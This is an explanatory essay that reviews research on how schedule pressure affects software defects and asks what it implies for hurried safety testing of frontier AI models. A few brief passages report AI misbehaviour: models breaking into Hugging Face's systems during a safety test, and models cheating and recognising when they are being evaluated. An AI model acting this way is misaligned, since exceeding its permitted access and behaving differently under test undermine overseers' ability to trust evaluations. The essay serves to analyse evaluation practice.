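# Deadline pressure, software defects and the race to release AI models

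## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Schedule pressure means having too little time for the work demanded. Software engineers have written about it since the 1970s, and many have tried to measure its effect on the programs they ship. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, also work to release dates and compete hard with one another. Before a release, they run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a weapon), harmful tendencies (such as deceiving its users), or weak safeguards. The software research might therefore tell us something about AI. If hurried programmers ship more defects, AI companies in a release race may also miss more dangers.

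A release race is competition in which each developer gains by releasing before its rivals. The usual worry about it is a chain with three links:

1. Competition shortens schedules.
2. Shorter schedules reduce the amount of testing, or its quality.
3. Reduced testing lets more serious problems through.

People tend to combine the rush to release AI and its effect on safety into a single claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as developers or states rushing AI systems out to gain an advantage, and so becoming more likely to release unsafe ones. That's a fair description of the fear, but the definition already assumes that rushing makes unsafe releases more likely.

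Any of the three links can fail while the others hold. A company under pressure from a rival might hire more testers and leave the schedule alone. It might shorten the schedule but start testing earlier, on half-trained versions of the model. Or it might drop some tests that would have found nothing. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the links are independent, the whole chain has only about a 51 per cent chance.

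The chain also leaves out a bad outcome. One anonymous expert in the same study expects firms to release models even when they know internally that very large harms are probable. In that case the testing worked and someone overrode the results, so a longer schedule would not have helped.

### How a defect enters software and escapes

A defect is a fault that makes a product behave differently from how it should. Suppose a shop wants to give free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a programmer writes the rule as "more than £50". The program runs without crashing, but it charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The mistake could also have started earlier, if the person who wrote down the shop's rule got it wrong and the programmer followed what they wrote.

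A colleague may catch the fault by reading the code, the programmer by running a few quick tests, or a tester by later trying out the whole site. But test orders of £30 and £70 will both give the right answer. Only someone who thinks to try £50 will see the fault, and thinking up awkward cases takes time. If nobody does so before release, a customer finds the fault afterwards, and it is then called an escaped defect.

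Testing also comes at a bad time in the schedule. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found more on quality assurance, meaning integration, testing and fixing, than on any other stage of a project. They suggest this is because quality assurance is the last step before release, and so falls just before the most critical deadline. If the design runs two weeks late and the release date doesn't move, the testers lose two weeks.

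### How a frontier model gets from training to the public

Developers produce a frontier model's behaviour through training rather than by writing it line by line. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In post-training, further training turns it into a usable assistant. Developers then have to find out how the resulting model behaves.

Anthropic described one such path in its June 2026 system card, a report on model testing, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company tested several snapshots of the model saved during training, so that its staff could judge the trend as well as the final version. They ran automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and sessions in which specialists tried to make the model misbehave. Anthropic did most of this in-house but also engaged outside evaluators. The company's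 experts wrote up their findings and took comments from colleagues. A designated officer then decided what the results meant for the company's assessment of risk.

Anthropic's own staff had meanwhile been using the model extensively. A developer's use of a model for real work is called internal deployment, and it often begins before the public gets the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual gap at weeks or months. Anthropic had an early version of a previous model, Claude Mythos Preview, available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April.

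In the public release, vetted partners got Mythos 5 and everyone else got Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra filters that react to requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized the filters' robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner, and would improve their precision later. This is a small, documented case of a launch date affecting the quality of a safeguard. If Anthropic's account is right, the imprecision mainly affected people with harmless requests that the filters caught by mistake. Time pressure can therefore lower quality without letting more danger through, so the last link needs its own evidence.

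The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model, or a near-final version, before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat it as one of three things an outside evaluator needs, along with access to the model and information about it. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses, using basic prompts and existing tests. Designing, debugging and rerunning a new test takes longer. They worry that evaluators will miss a dangerous ability the model has. This kind of false negative is the closest equivalent in AI testing to an escaped defect.

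They argue from reasoning rather than experiment, and they assume that staffing stays constant, so that more days mean more expert hours. They also admit that, besides causing delay, a long window may let the developer keep changing the model, so the evaluators may end up having tested something rather different from what the public gets.

The comparison with software is weakest at release. A shop's faulty delivery rule does no harm until customers use the site, but an AI model could do harm earlier, because it may already have access to its developer's code, training systems and security controls. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that nobody outside can tell whether developers assess a model as thoroughly before internal deployment as before public release. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that OpenAI's models had broken into the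 systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, concluded that public release is no longer the barrier that matters most.

If Hobbhahn is right, even a long window before release can start too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access so they can examine how a company uses and monitors its models internally. The number of days before launch would then be a poor measure of how much scrutiny a model had received.

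### Frequent releases, short windows and felt pressure

Arguments about haste in AI often conflate three facts, none of which implies the others. A company may release models often, its evaluators may get little time with each one, or its staff may feel rushed.

A developer could release a model every month and still test each one for three months, if the tests overlap. Another could release one model a year and test it for only three days. Release frequency alone would make the first developer look more worrying, even though it tests each model for much longer.

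European rules even make room for frequent releases with no outside testing at all. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. But a company may skip the outside evaluators when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on tests of the relevant abilities, beyond a negligible margin, and the company must see no new way for it to cause serious harm. A run of minor updates could therefore fill a release calendar without anyone having cut a window short. (Whether companies judge "similarly safe" correctly when they are in a hurry is another matter.)

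Felt pressure is different again, and software researchers have had to be careful about it. Kuutila and colleagues found two families of definition. One starts from the plan. Nan and colleagues, for example, measured pressure as

(estimated time − time agreed with the customer) ÷ estimated time

so a project that the engineers estimate at ten months, and that the sales team promises in eight, scores 0.2. The other family starts from people, who report in questionnaires how scarce time seems to them. The two can disagree. A generous estimate makes a comfortable project look squeezed on paper, and an experienced team may shrug off a deadline that frightens a new one. The review mentions a study from accounting in which professionals did better under time pressure while students did worse.

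Schedule pressure can also rise in AI testing without the testing window getting shorter, for example if the window stays at 20 days while the number of necessary tests doubles. The outside testers who spoke to Axios complained of getting days where they once had weeks, but they also described sharing a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hitting its usage limits. An evaluator in that position could officially have a month but get far less usable testing time.

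### Which evidence bears on which link

The largest body of work on the claim that competition shortens schedules is theoretical. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces it from models of patent races in 1979, through a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, to several models published this year. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one of these, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, every firm moves a larger share to speed. The model gives a clear account of the incentive, but it assumes that whatever goes to speed comes out of safety, so it is not evidence that faster companies test less.

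Theoretical results are also mixed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between launching now and spending a period on beta testing, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the technology is safe. A firm that launches first wins a larger market share. Its launch also shows everyone whether its product is safe, and because the two products are similar, the rival learns something about its own.

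In the model, competition can lead firms to launch too early or to hold back too much. If going first is valuable enough, both firms may launch early even when their combined earnings would be higher if they waited. If beta testing is a poor guide and the products are much alike, a firm may hold back to learn from its rival's launch whether the technology is safe. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from launching too early to holding back too much, until the risk is so high that neither launches first, with or without competition. The model doesn't establish which of these cases describes the real AI industry, which is an empirical question.

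Experiments get a little closer to behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a stylised race in which unsafe development was faster. Players were more likely to choose it when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. This supports the idea that rivalry changes choices, at least among people playing a game without a real model or company at stake. Better evidence would be a record of a developer moving a release date forward because of a rival's announcement. Studies of scientists racing to publish the same discovery are closer to that kind of evidence, since the rivals and dates are real.

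According to Kuutila and colleagues, time pressure in software usually comes from bad cost estimates, which lead people to promise work too soon, and seldom from competition. The software literature therefore offers little evidence on whether competition shortens schedules, but a good deal on what happens once a schedule is too short. In the most direct studies, researchers give testers or reviewers different amounts of time and count the defects they find. The equivalent evidence for AI would be a list of the tests that evaluators planned to run but dropped.

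The hardest part of the claim to establish is that reduced testing lets serious problems through, because the evidence arrives after release and has to be traced back to the testing. Software companies keep records of the defects their customers report. Drug regulators who decide under legal deadlines offer another comparison, since safety problems with a medicine can surface years after approval. To blame an AI model's failure on haste, an investigator would have to show that a particular test was cut and would have caught the problem.

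### What the comparison with software can do

Evidence that rushed software testers miss more defects is also some evidence that rushed AI evaluations miss more problems. How strong it is depends on whether time pressure causes the misses in the same way in both fields.

Deadline pressure plausibly affects software testing and AI evaluation in some of the same ways. A rushed software tester and an evaluator who has time only for ready-made tests both lack the hours to think up unusual cases. Other mechanisms carry over badly. We can learn little from tired programmers' mistakes about an automated test that runs the same way at any hour, and studies of human testers don't help where the limit is computing power. Some obstacles have no counterpart in ordinary software. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when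 someone is evaluating them. Ordinary software doesn't behave better because a tester is watching. More days might or might not help with that problem, and we can't find out from software studies.

The comparison with software cannot provide a defect rate for AI. Suppose a study found that rushed software projects shipped 30 per cent more defects (an invented figure). To apply that figure to an AI model, we would first have to decide what to count. Software engineers count defects against a specification of what the program should do, and they can find thousands, most of them minor. A dangerous ability in an AI model may violate no specification, since nobody planned it, and there is no agreed unit for counting such abilities. Nobody knows how many go undetected when testing is unhurried either, so a percentage increase could not be converted into a number of missed abilities. Severity also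 matters more than the count, since a hundred extra faults in a shopping site may do less harm than one missed ability to help with a biological weapon.

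## How much do defects rise when software schedules are tight?

Most studies suggest that tight schedules increase defects, but nobody has a single reliable figure for the increase, even for ordinary software. Only a handful of the studies followed real projects, and their results range from no detectable rise to an increase of nearly 50%.

### Nine papers against three

The widest count comes from Kuutila and colleagues, who reviewed 102 papers and counted only those that measured actual outcomes and ran statistical tests, leaving out questionnaires. Nine papers found lower quality under time pressure, and three found higher quality. Seven found gains in efficiency, which for a whole project means finishing sooner or with less labour, and two found losses. Two more found that some pressure improves efficiency but too much reduces it, an inverted U.

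The nine-to-three count is limited evidence because the reviewers counted the direction of each result and deliberately set no threshold for statistical significance. They reasoned, fairly, that several results that each narrowly miss the usual threshold can add up to good evidence. But the count also includes very weak results. One of the nine has a p-value of 0.4, which means that if pressure had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40 per cent of the time. Two of the three contrary results are weaker still, with p-values above 0.9.

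The review's tally also seems to count three of the thirteen papers in its summary table on both sides, because they tested more than one task, measure or kind of pressure and got results in both directions. It leaves out two papers that found no significant effect on quality. If each paper counts only once, six lean towards lower quality, three are mixed, two show no significant effect, and two didn't measure quality.

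That still favours the view that pressure lowers quality, since no paper shows a clear improvement on every measure. But two of the six papers are laboratory experiments, and another measured client satisfaction. Only the other three studied company projects and counted defects or failures.

Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls because people have less time, or use less of it. The efficiency results fit this explanation. People under pressure often get more done per hour, but not always enough to make up for having fewer hours.

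### What happened in company projects

The clearest percentage comes from *Sources of errors in distributed development projects* (Cataldo, 2010), an analysis of 209 projects with teams in different places. The expected number of defects was 47.1 per cent higher at the highest time pressure in the data than at the lowest.

That is the gap between the extremes, and most projects lie somewhere between them. If we assume, for illustration, that defects rise evenly along the scale, a project a quarter of the way up would have about 12 per cent more defects than one at the bottom. Cataldo also measured deadline pressure only indirectly, by how unevenly a team completed its tasks from month to month, on the theory that a team is under more pressure in a month crowded with tasks.

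Cataldo and Herbsleb later studied which features failed when teams combined the parts of one large project, which had 1.5 million lines of code and 1,195 features. According to the review, each additional week was associated with a 0.8 per cent lower likelihood of failure. Ten more weeks would therefore correspond to a modest reduction of roughly 8 per cent.

Other companies' records show no clear effect. Hale and colleagues compared expedited projects with ordinary ones at a single company and found no significant rise in defects. Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, studied 37 projects at four firms with the top rating on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how well an organisation controls and improves its software development. They measured schedule pressure by how much management cut the team's own estimate during planning, and quality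 by the number of defects found in the first three months of use. Program size was the only factor that significantly predicted the number of defects.

Agrawal and Chari conclude that highly mature methods reduce the influence of nearly everything except size. That may be right, since a firm that won't release a program until it has passed every required check has some protection against a hurried manager. But the study didn't include any less mature firms for comparison, and its predictions of defects were off by about 49 per cent on average. With only 37 projects and a model that imprecise, the study could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 20 per cent.

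Another approach is to trace each defect to its causes. *Classification and evaluation of defects in a project retrospective* (Leszak, Perry and Stoll, 2002) describes such a study at Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker, where about 180 people had spent 19 months on a new release of a device for optical networks. Analysts from the project then examined a sample of 427 defect reports, recorded the causes of each, and judged that time pressure had contributed to 40 per cent of all defects.

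Kuutila and colleagues call time pressure the root cause of those defects, which is too strong a claim. Analysts could name several causes for one defect, and they blamed inadequate reviews even more often, in 48 per cent of cases. If people skimped on a review because they were in a hurry, the defect could be counted under both causes. The judgements were also rough. On average, the defects were about a year old and the analysts spent 19 minutes on each, and analysts often disagreed about the same defect.

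Still, the figure gives a rough upper limit. If a longer schedule would have prevented every defect linked to time pressure, the project would have had 60 defects for every 100 it did have, so pressure would have raised the total by two-thirds. The true increase was probably smaller, because some of those defects had other causes that a longer schedule would not have removed.

The Lucent project also suggests that pressure affects some kinds of work much more than others. The analysts linked time pressure to 70 per cent of algorithm defects (wrong or inefficient methods of working something out), but only 17 per cent of functionality defects (features that are missing or don't meet the requirements). One plausible reason is that a difficult algorithm takes sustained thought, which people can't easily speed up, whereas a missing feature may result from a misunderstanding that more time wouldn't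 have corrected.

The mix of defects that escaped to customers was different from the mix that the project found overall. Algorithm defects made up 34 per cent of the total but only 14 per cent of those that surfaced after release. Functionality defects made up 21 per cent of the total and 68 per cent of the escaped defects. If the links with time pressure were the same for escaped defects as for the rest, pressure would have played a part in only about a quarter of the escaped ones.

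That assumption may well be wrong, though. Among the defects that surfaced after release, 30 per cent had been introduced while fixing another defect, compared with 5 per cent on average. Leszak and colleagues suggest that pressure at the very end of the project may explain this. One would expect people to introduce more defects when they rush a fix, and in the last days before release there is little time left to catch them.

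Some of the most striking figures about deadlines are weak evidence of their effect. Verner and colleagues, for example, found that the delivery date had affected the development process in 93 per cent of failed projects. Without the same figure for successful projects, we can't tell whether the date contributed to the failures. That figure might be nearly as high, since most projects in the industry run late.

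### Does a little pressure help?

Managers sometimes defend tight deadlines on the grounds that people work better with some pressure. This fits the Yerkes–Dodson law, which psychologists have known since the early twentieth century. As people become more alert and keyed up, their performance improves up to a point and then gets worse, so a graph of performance against pressure is an inverted U. If the graph shows the time or labour a project takes, where less is better, the curve is an ordinary U.

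Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, looked for such a curve in projects that one technology firm had carried out between 1984 and 1994. They fitted an equation with this core, where *P* is the fraction that management cut from the team's estimate:

time taken = *a* + *bP* + *cP*²

They adjusted the time for the size of the program and included terms for its complexity, quality and the maturity of the firm's methods. The squared term allows the line to curve. If *c* is positive and *b* is negative, the time taken falls at first as *P* rises, reaches its lowest point at *P* = −*b*/2*c*, and then rises increasingly fast.

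The researchers found a U-shaped relationship between how far management cut a team's estimate and both the time and the labour the project took. Projects finished soonest when the estimate had been cut by 55 per cent, and took the least labour when it had been cut by 74 per cent. This would mean that a team asking for 20 months finishes soonest if its managers allow it nine, which is hard to believe as general advice. Perhaps the teams had padded their estimates, or perhaps only a few projects had faced cuts that deep, in which case the position of the lowest point would depend heavily on those few. The sample was small, and the U for labour was statistically significant under only one of the two methods they used.

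Nan and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to quality, which they measured as lines of code per defect found in late testing. They found no significant effect and concluded that managers could tighten schedules without harming quality. This conclusion is too confident, because finding no effect in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none.

Nan and Harter returned to the question in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (2009), with data from a much larger firm (66 projects, according to the review). This time they separated schedule pressure from budget pressure, meaning too little money for the work demanded. The two can have different effects. At a telecoms company that Lavallée and Robillard studied, tight budgets stopped anyone from building a proper company-wide solution to a technical problem, so at least 12 teams each used the same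 cheap patch. More time wouldn't have helped unless someone had also paid for the shared solution.

Nan and Harter found that the time and labour projects took both followed significant U-shaped curves as budget pressure rose. They had predicted the same for schedule pressure but found no significant curve. On the review's reading of their results, tighter schedules went with shorter projects and, less certainly, with less labour. Nan and Harter suggest that clients' involvement in the projects might have reduced the potential benefits of schedule pressure. Another possibility is that few of the schedules were tight enough for pressure to backfire.

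Nan and Harter's paper is a poor source on defects, although it counts on both sides of the nine-to-three tally. They held quality constant so that they could study time and labour. Kuutila and colleagues took their quality figures from simple correlations in the paper's appendix and report them inconsistently. In their text, quality rises with schedule pressure and falls with budget pressure, but in their table the directions are reversed. The mix-up may come from how quality was measured. A positive correlation means better software if "quality" means lines of code per defect, as it did in the 2003 study, but worse software if it means defects per line. Either way, a simple correlation doesn't account for the projects' size or difficulty, so it is safer to leave this result out.

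Practical advice has sometimes gone further than the research. A Mountain Goat Software blog post cites Nan and Harter for the finding that cutting a team's estimate by up to 20 per cent shortens delivery. But Nan and Harter found no significant curve for schedule pressure, so their study doesn't establish 20 per cent as a safe limit for deadlines. The figure is also far below the 55 per cent in the earlier study.

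Surveys of teams give the inverted U limited further support. Maruping and colleagues studied how time pressure related to the way teams worked together. The review counts their result as a significant inverted U, but *The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects* (Basten, 2017) quotes their own conclusion that the pattern only partly supported the idea. The harm from high pressure disappeared in teams whose leaders were good at pacing the work, for instance by setting interim milestones.

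None of these curves describes defects. Both entries in the tally concern time and labour, and the two papers behind the "inverted U" entry share two authors. A project can finish sooner with less labour and still ship more defects, so evidence that moderate pressure speeds up work doesn't show that quality is unaffected.

### Why cost models disagree with the field data

Before a project starts, managers often use a cost model, a formula or simulation that predicts how much labour the project will need. Many of these models account for schedule compression, which means setting a deadline shorter than the model's normal schedule for that kind of project. Kuutila and colleagues compared fourteen of them and found that compression raises total labour in eight and lowers it in only two. The field studies and experiments mostly suggest that compression lowers it.

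The models don't agree with one another about longer schedules either:

| Model | Labour if the schedule is shortened | Labour if it is lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's model | rises | falls |
| COCOMO (1981) | rises | rises |
| COCOMO II (2000) | rises | no effect |
| Minimum Software Cost Model | falls | rises |

Part of the disagreement is about staffing. A manager who must deliver sooner may add people, and new people need training and coordination. QSM, a company that keeps a large database of finished projects, compared small teams with large ones in *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression*. For a typical information system of 100,000 lines, a team of 32 finished only about a week sooner than a team of four. The larger team used 178 person-months of labour instead of 24.5 and created more than five times as many defects. QSM argues that fixing those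 defects used up the time that the extra people should have saved.

The fivefold difference is between teams of different sizes, so it doesn't measure the effect of schedule pressure. Companies may well give harder projects to larger teams, even when the programs are equally long. Still, it suggests how a tighter schedule could raise labour when managers respond by hiring, while pressure on a fixed team lowers it.

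The studies also measure labour over different periods. Agrawal and Chari, like Nan and colleagues, counted labour only until the customer accepted the program, so their figures leave out later repairs. Some simulation models include those repairs. In Rahmandad and Weiss's model, which is based on interviews, developers under pressure work harder but skip reviews, tests and documentation, which creates more maintenance work later. Pressure could therefore reduce the labour needed to reach release but increase the total over the program's life. Kuutila and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the gains come in the short term and the drawbacks build up later.

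Studies also differ in what they count as a normal schedule. The field studies usually measure pressure against the team's own estimate, and cutting a generous estimate may only remove idle time. The cost models calculate a normal schedule, and users rate how compressed their project is relative to it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, found that people are generally too optimistic about this. They compared COCOMO II's compression ratings with the real schedules of 161 industry projects, and their revised ratings made the model's estimates 6 per cent more accurate.

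It seems quite likely that no single rule about schedule pressure and labour holds for all real projects. Mukhopadhyay and Kekre found that pressure was associated with less labour across 58 projects, and the result was highly significant. Langer and colleagues found that schedule pressure was associated with higher costs and less satisfied clients. In Jeffery's older data on 47 projects, labour rose with schedule compression in some cases and fell in others.

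In all six models that address quality, it falls when the schedule shrinks. Their agreement reflects what experienced people believe, but it adds little to the evidence because the modellers built in this assumption, often after interviewing managers and developers.

### The likely direction and size

Tight schedules probably increase the number of defects. This conclusion rests mainly on the clear results from company projects, which point that way, while the contrary results are either statistically weak or hard to interpret. The evidence is limited, though, because the two significant field results on defects and failures share a first author, and neither study measured deadline pressure.

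An increase in defects of between zero and about 50 per cent would fit most of what researchers have found. Cataldo's 47 per cent compares the most pressured projects with the least pressured, and even the generous reading of the Lucent figures gives an increase of only two-thirds. For a moderately pressured project, 10 or 20 per cent is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. Defects may rise a good deal more in work that depends on difficult algorithms. Nothing in the project data suggests that schedule pressure by itself multiplies defects several times over.

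How a company makes its software may matter far more than schedule pressure. Agrawal and Chari cite figures from Motorola, where defects fell sevenfold, from 890 per million lines (adjusted for programming language) to about 126, as one unit rose from the second to the fifth level of the maturity scale. Other things surely changed at Motorola during that time, so better methods may not account for all of the drop, but it is much larger than any effect of schedule pressure in these studies.

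These figures also mostly cover defects in general, including many that testers caught before release. Of the company studies that related schedule pressure to defects, only Agrawal and Chari's clearly counted escaped defects alone, and it found no significant rise.

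## How far can the defect counts be trusted?

A defect count includes only the defects that somebody found and recorded, so it depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many defects there were. Schedule pressure can change both. Some of the resulting errors make pressure look more harmful than it is and others hide harm, so adjusting every estimate in the same direction would not correct them.

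### Imposed pressure and felt pressure

These studies measure pressure in very different ways. Nan and colleagues compared estimates with plans, and Cataldo looked for uneven workloads. Banker and Kemerer asked project leaders whether deadline pressure had been above average. Austin, in a theoretical paper, treated pressure as the probability that a deadline is unrealistic. Basten warns against combining results based on such different definitions without first reconciling them.

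Even a time limit set by researchers may not make people feel much pressure. In *A Multimodal Approach Combining Biometrics and Self-Report Instruments for Monitoring Stress* (2025), the researchers cut the time for a programming task from 20 minutes to 15 and found no measurable stress response. If 20 minutes was a fair estimate, Nan's formula gives a pressure of 0.25. One participant said time was the only thing that added to the stress, so people had noticed the limit, but it apparently didn't trouble them much.

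Random errors in measuring deadline pressure usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose rushed projects average 120 defects and unhurried ones 100, but a researcher puts a quarter of each kind in the wrong group. The two groups will then average 115 and 105, and a real increase of 20 per cent will look like less than 10 per cent.

The errors may not be random, though. A project leader who fills in a questionnaire after a disastrous release may remember more pressure than there was, which would exaggerate the effect. Cataldo's measure could exaggerate it too. According to Kuutila and colleagues, the tasks he counted were modification requests, which can include requests to fix defects. If his data included such repairs, many defects late in a project would have made the workload uneven, and the project would have scored high on pressure even with a comfortable schedule.

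### Fewer tests find fewer defects

Suppose that two companies each write a program of 10,000 lines. One has a comfortable schedule. The other is in a hurry, so its programmers make more mistakes and its testers have time to find only half of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Comfortable schedule | Rushed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the program | 100 | 120 |
| Share found before release | 80% | 50% |
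| Defects found before release | 80 | 60 |
| Defects left for users | 20 | 60 |

The rushed program has 20 per cent more defects than the other program, and its users get three times as many. But its test report lists 25 per cent fewer, so anyone who compares the reports will think it is better. It will look better as long as its testers find less than two-thirds of its 120 defects, because testers found 80 in the other program.

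The number of defects left for users doesn't show the 20 per cent increase either, because it combines the effect of extra mistakes with the effect of weaker testing. It is still the better guide to how much hurry harms users.

This problem undermines the finding by Nan and colleagues that schedule pressure doesn't affect quality. They measured quality as lines of code per defect found in late testing. By that measure, the rushed project in the table would score 167, better than the comfortable project's 125. Pressure could have caused more defects in the projects they studied while reducing the testing that would have revealed them, and the measure might have shown no change.

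Cataldo's 47 per cent is also hard to interpret. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017) note in *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* that his main outcome was the number of defects reported during integration and testing. If the teams under pressure tested less, the true increase was larger. But if their programmers skipped their own early checks, more defects would have remained at integration, and the count would have risen even if nobody had made more mistakes.

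Confusing defects found before release with those found after it can obscure any effect of schedules. In the project that *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes, testers found 110 defects in 22,444 lines of code and users reported two. The rate was 4.9 defects per thousand lines before release and 0.09 after it, a 55-fold difference within one program. The paper compares both figures with an average of 5.9 for programs in the same language. That average comes from a survey of 57 older studies, which doesn't consistently specify which kind of count it used.

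*Software Metrics and Risk* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes data from a very large system made up of modules, or self-contained parts. The modules with the most faults before release tended to have very few afterwards, and those with the most faults in use were ones in which testers had found none. Fenton and Neil attribute this to uneven testing, with the first group tested very well and the second hardly at all.

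That explanation is plausible, but *New Directions*, an online account of the same research, acknowledges that the researchers had no data on testing effort. Two later studies repeated the analysis on other telecoms products. Both found instead that the same modules tended to be faulty before and after release, according to FORRT's *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The later study, *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013), counted faults from site tests as "post-release", although the product had not yet gone into operation.

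So a short list of defects from testing may mean that the program is good or that nobody looked very hard, and only a record of the testing effort can help to tell these apart. (A short list of known problems in an AI model is ambiguous for the same reason.)

### Hard projects are both late and faulty

Differences in difficulty between projects can make deadline pressure look harmful even when it has no effect. Suppose a company has 100 easy projects with 50 defects each and 100 hard ones with 100 each. Hard projects are easier to underestimate, so 80 of them run short of time, compared with 20 of the easy ones. Even if pressure has no effect on defects, the rushed projects will average 90 defects and the unhurried ones 60, a difference of 50 per cent, which is about the size of Cataldo's result.

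Defects can also cause deadline pressure. Ebert and Jones, as summarised by Kuutila and colleagues, observed that projects that are better at removing defects tend to have shorter schedules. If a program is full of defects when testing begins, it stays in testing because it doesn't work, and the team falls behind. A researcher looking at the project afterwards sees both a tight deadline and a long list of defects.

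Researchers try to correct for this by adjusting for the size or complexity of the program. This removes some of the bias, but probably not most of it. In the system that Fenton and Neil describe, larger modules had more faults, but size predicted the number of faults poorly, and a standard measure of complexity was not much better. Two programs of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are to get right, and project databases rarely record that difficulty.

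The bias could occasionally make pressure look less harmful than it is. If a manager gives the most urgent work to the best programmers, urgent projects will look safer than they would be with an ordinary team. On balance, though, project difficulty more likely exaggerates the harm from pressure, because projects are so often underestimated.

### One defect can matter more than a hundred

A simple count gives a misspelt label the same weight as a fault that exposes everyone's passwords. The 2017 paper by Kuutila and colleagues cites a study of the web browser Firefox after its makers switched to rapid releases. The number of bugs didn't increase, but the number that people described as "showstoppers" did. A researcher who had counted only bugs would have reported no harm. (Rapid releases aren't the same as schedule pressure. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that deadlines do less damage when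 an unfinished feature can wait for the next release.)

Defect counts after release also depend on how many people use the product and how they use it. Fenton and Neil built a model that links a module's complexity, design effort, testing and use through a network of probabilities. In one example, testers put a lot of effort into a complex module and find between 30 and 40 defects. The model estimates that about 13 remain, but that only about five will be found with moderate use. The probabilities came partly from expert judgement, so the example only illustrates the problem.

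A defect count can rise because more people are looking for defects. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet connections, is a possible example. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020), the project was almost moribund when the Heartbleed vulnerability drew wide attention to it in 2014, even though public web servers and over a billion mobile devices depended on it. New investment followed, but OpenSSL's developers then patched more serious vulnerabilities in 2015 and 2016. Caswell, one of the developers, told SecurityWeek that this was because security researchers had become more interested in the project. Judged by the counts alone, the software would seem to have got worse while investment in it was growing.

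This can reverse the comparison between the two programs in the table. If the unhurried program is popular and its users report 18 of its 20 remaining defects, while the rushed one has few users, who report 15 of its 60, the rushed program will look better after release as well.

### Missing projects and convenient explanations

A cancelled project usually leaves no record of how many defects its users would have met. Nan and colleagues measured each project's duration up to the day the customer accepted the product, so they could not have measured a project that no customer accepted. Fenton and Neil similarly criticise models for predicting labour because they are based on projects that "just happened to have been completed".

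The missing projects probably make deadline pressure look less harmful than it is, because the pressure may cause some of the cancellations. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, people were less willing to continue with a troubled software project when time pressure was high. Suppose eight of ten rushed projects have 100 defects each and the other two have 300 each. The average is 140, but it falls to 100 if managers cancel the two worst. Cancelling them may well be the right decision, but it removes the best evidence of what went wrong from the data.

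People's explanations after the fact tend to bias the evidence in the opposite direction, because it is comfortable to blame a deadline that somebody else usually set. Kuutila and colleagues were wary of such explanations, so they excluded papers that mentioned time pressure only as a possible reason for an unexpected result. The Lucent analysts were more systematic, but they too had to reconstruct the causes long after the event.

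However, developers don't blame deadlines for everything. When Nugroho and Chaudron asked why finished code departs from its design, respondents ranked meeting a deadline as the least important of the factors listed, and 27 per cent said that it never had this effect. Hindsight makes the percentages from such surveys unreliable, but they still have some value.

### Recounting the studies

The review counts nine papers against three, but it weights a result at p = 0.4 the same as one at p = 0.001. If we keep only results below the usual threshold of 0.05, the count becomes seven to one. The one contrary result and one of the seven both come from Nan and Harter's paper, from simple correlations that the review reports inconsistently. Without that paper, the count is six to zero.

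Apart from Nan and Harter's, the review's summary table lists 14 tests of quality. Six found significantly worse quality under pressure and none found significantly better quality, which is hard to put down to chance. If pressure had no effect, fewer than one of the 14 would be significant on average, and it would be as likely to favour pressure as to count against it. According to the review, though, researchers who find no effect may have more trouble getting published, so there may be other tests that nobody has seen.

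The six papers use different measures of quality. Cataldo's two concern defects or failures in companies' software. The other four measured client satisfaction, the defects that student testers found, the number of correct database queries, and how often people's eyes settled on the information in front of them. The last study counts as significant evidence of lower quality based on one of its three measures, and it's debatable whether looking at fewer things means lower quality.

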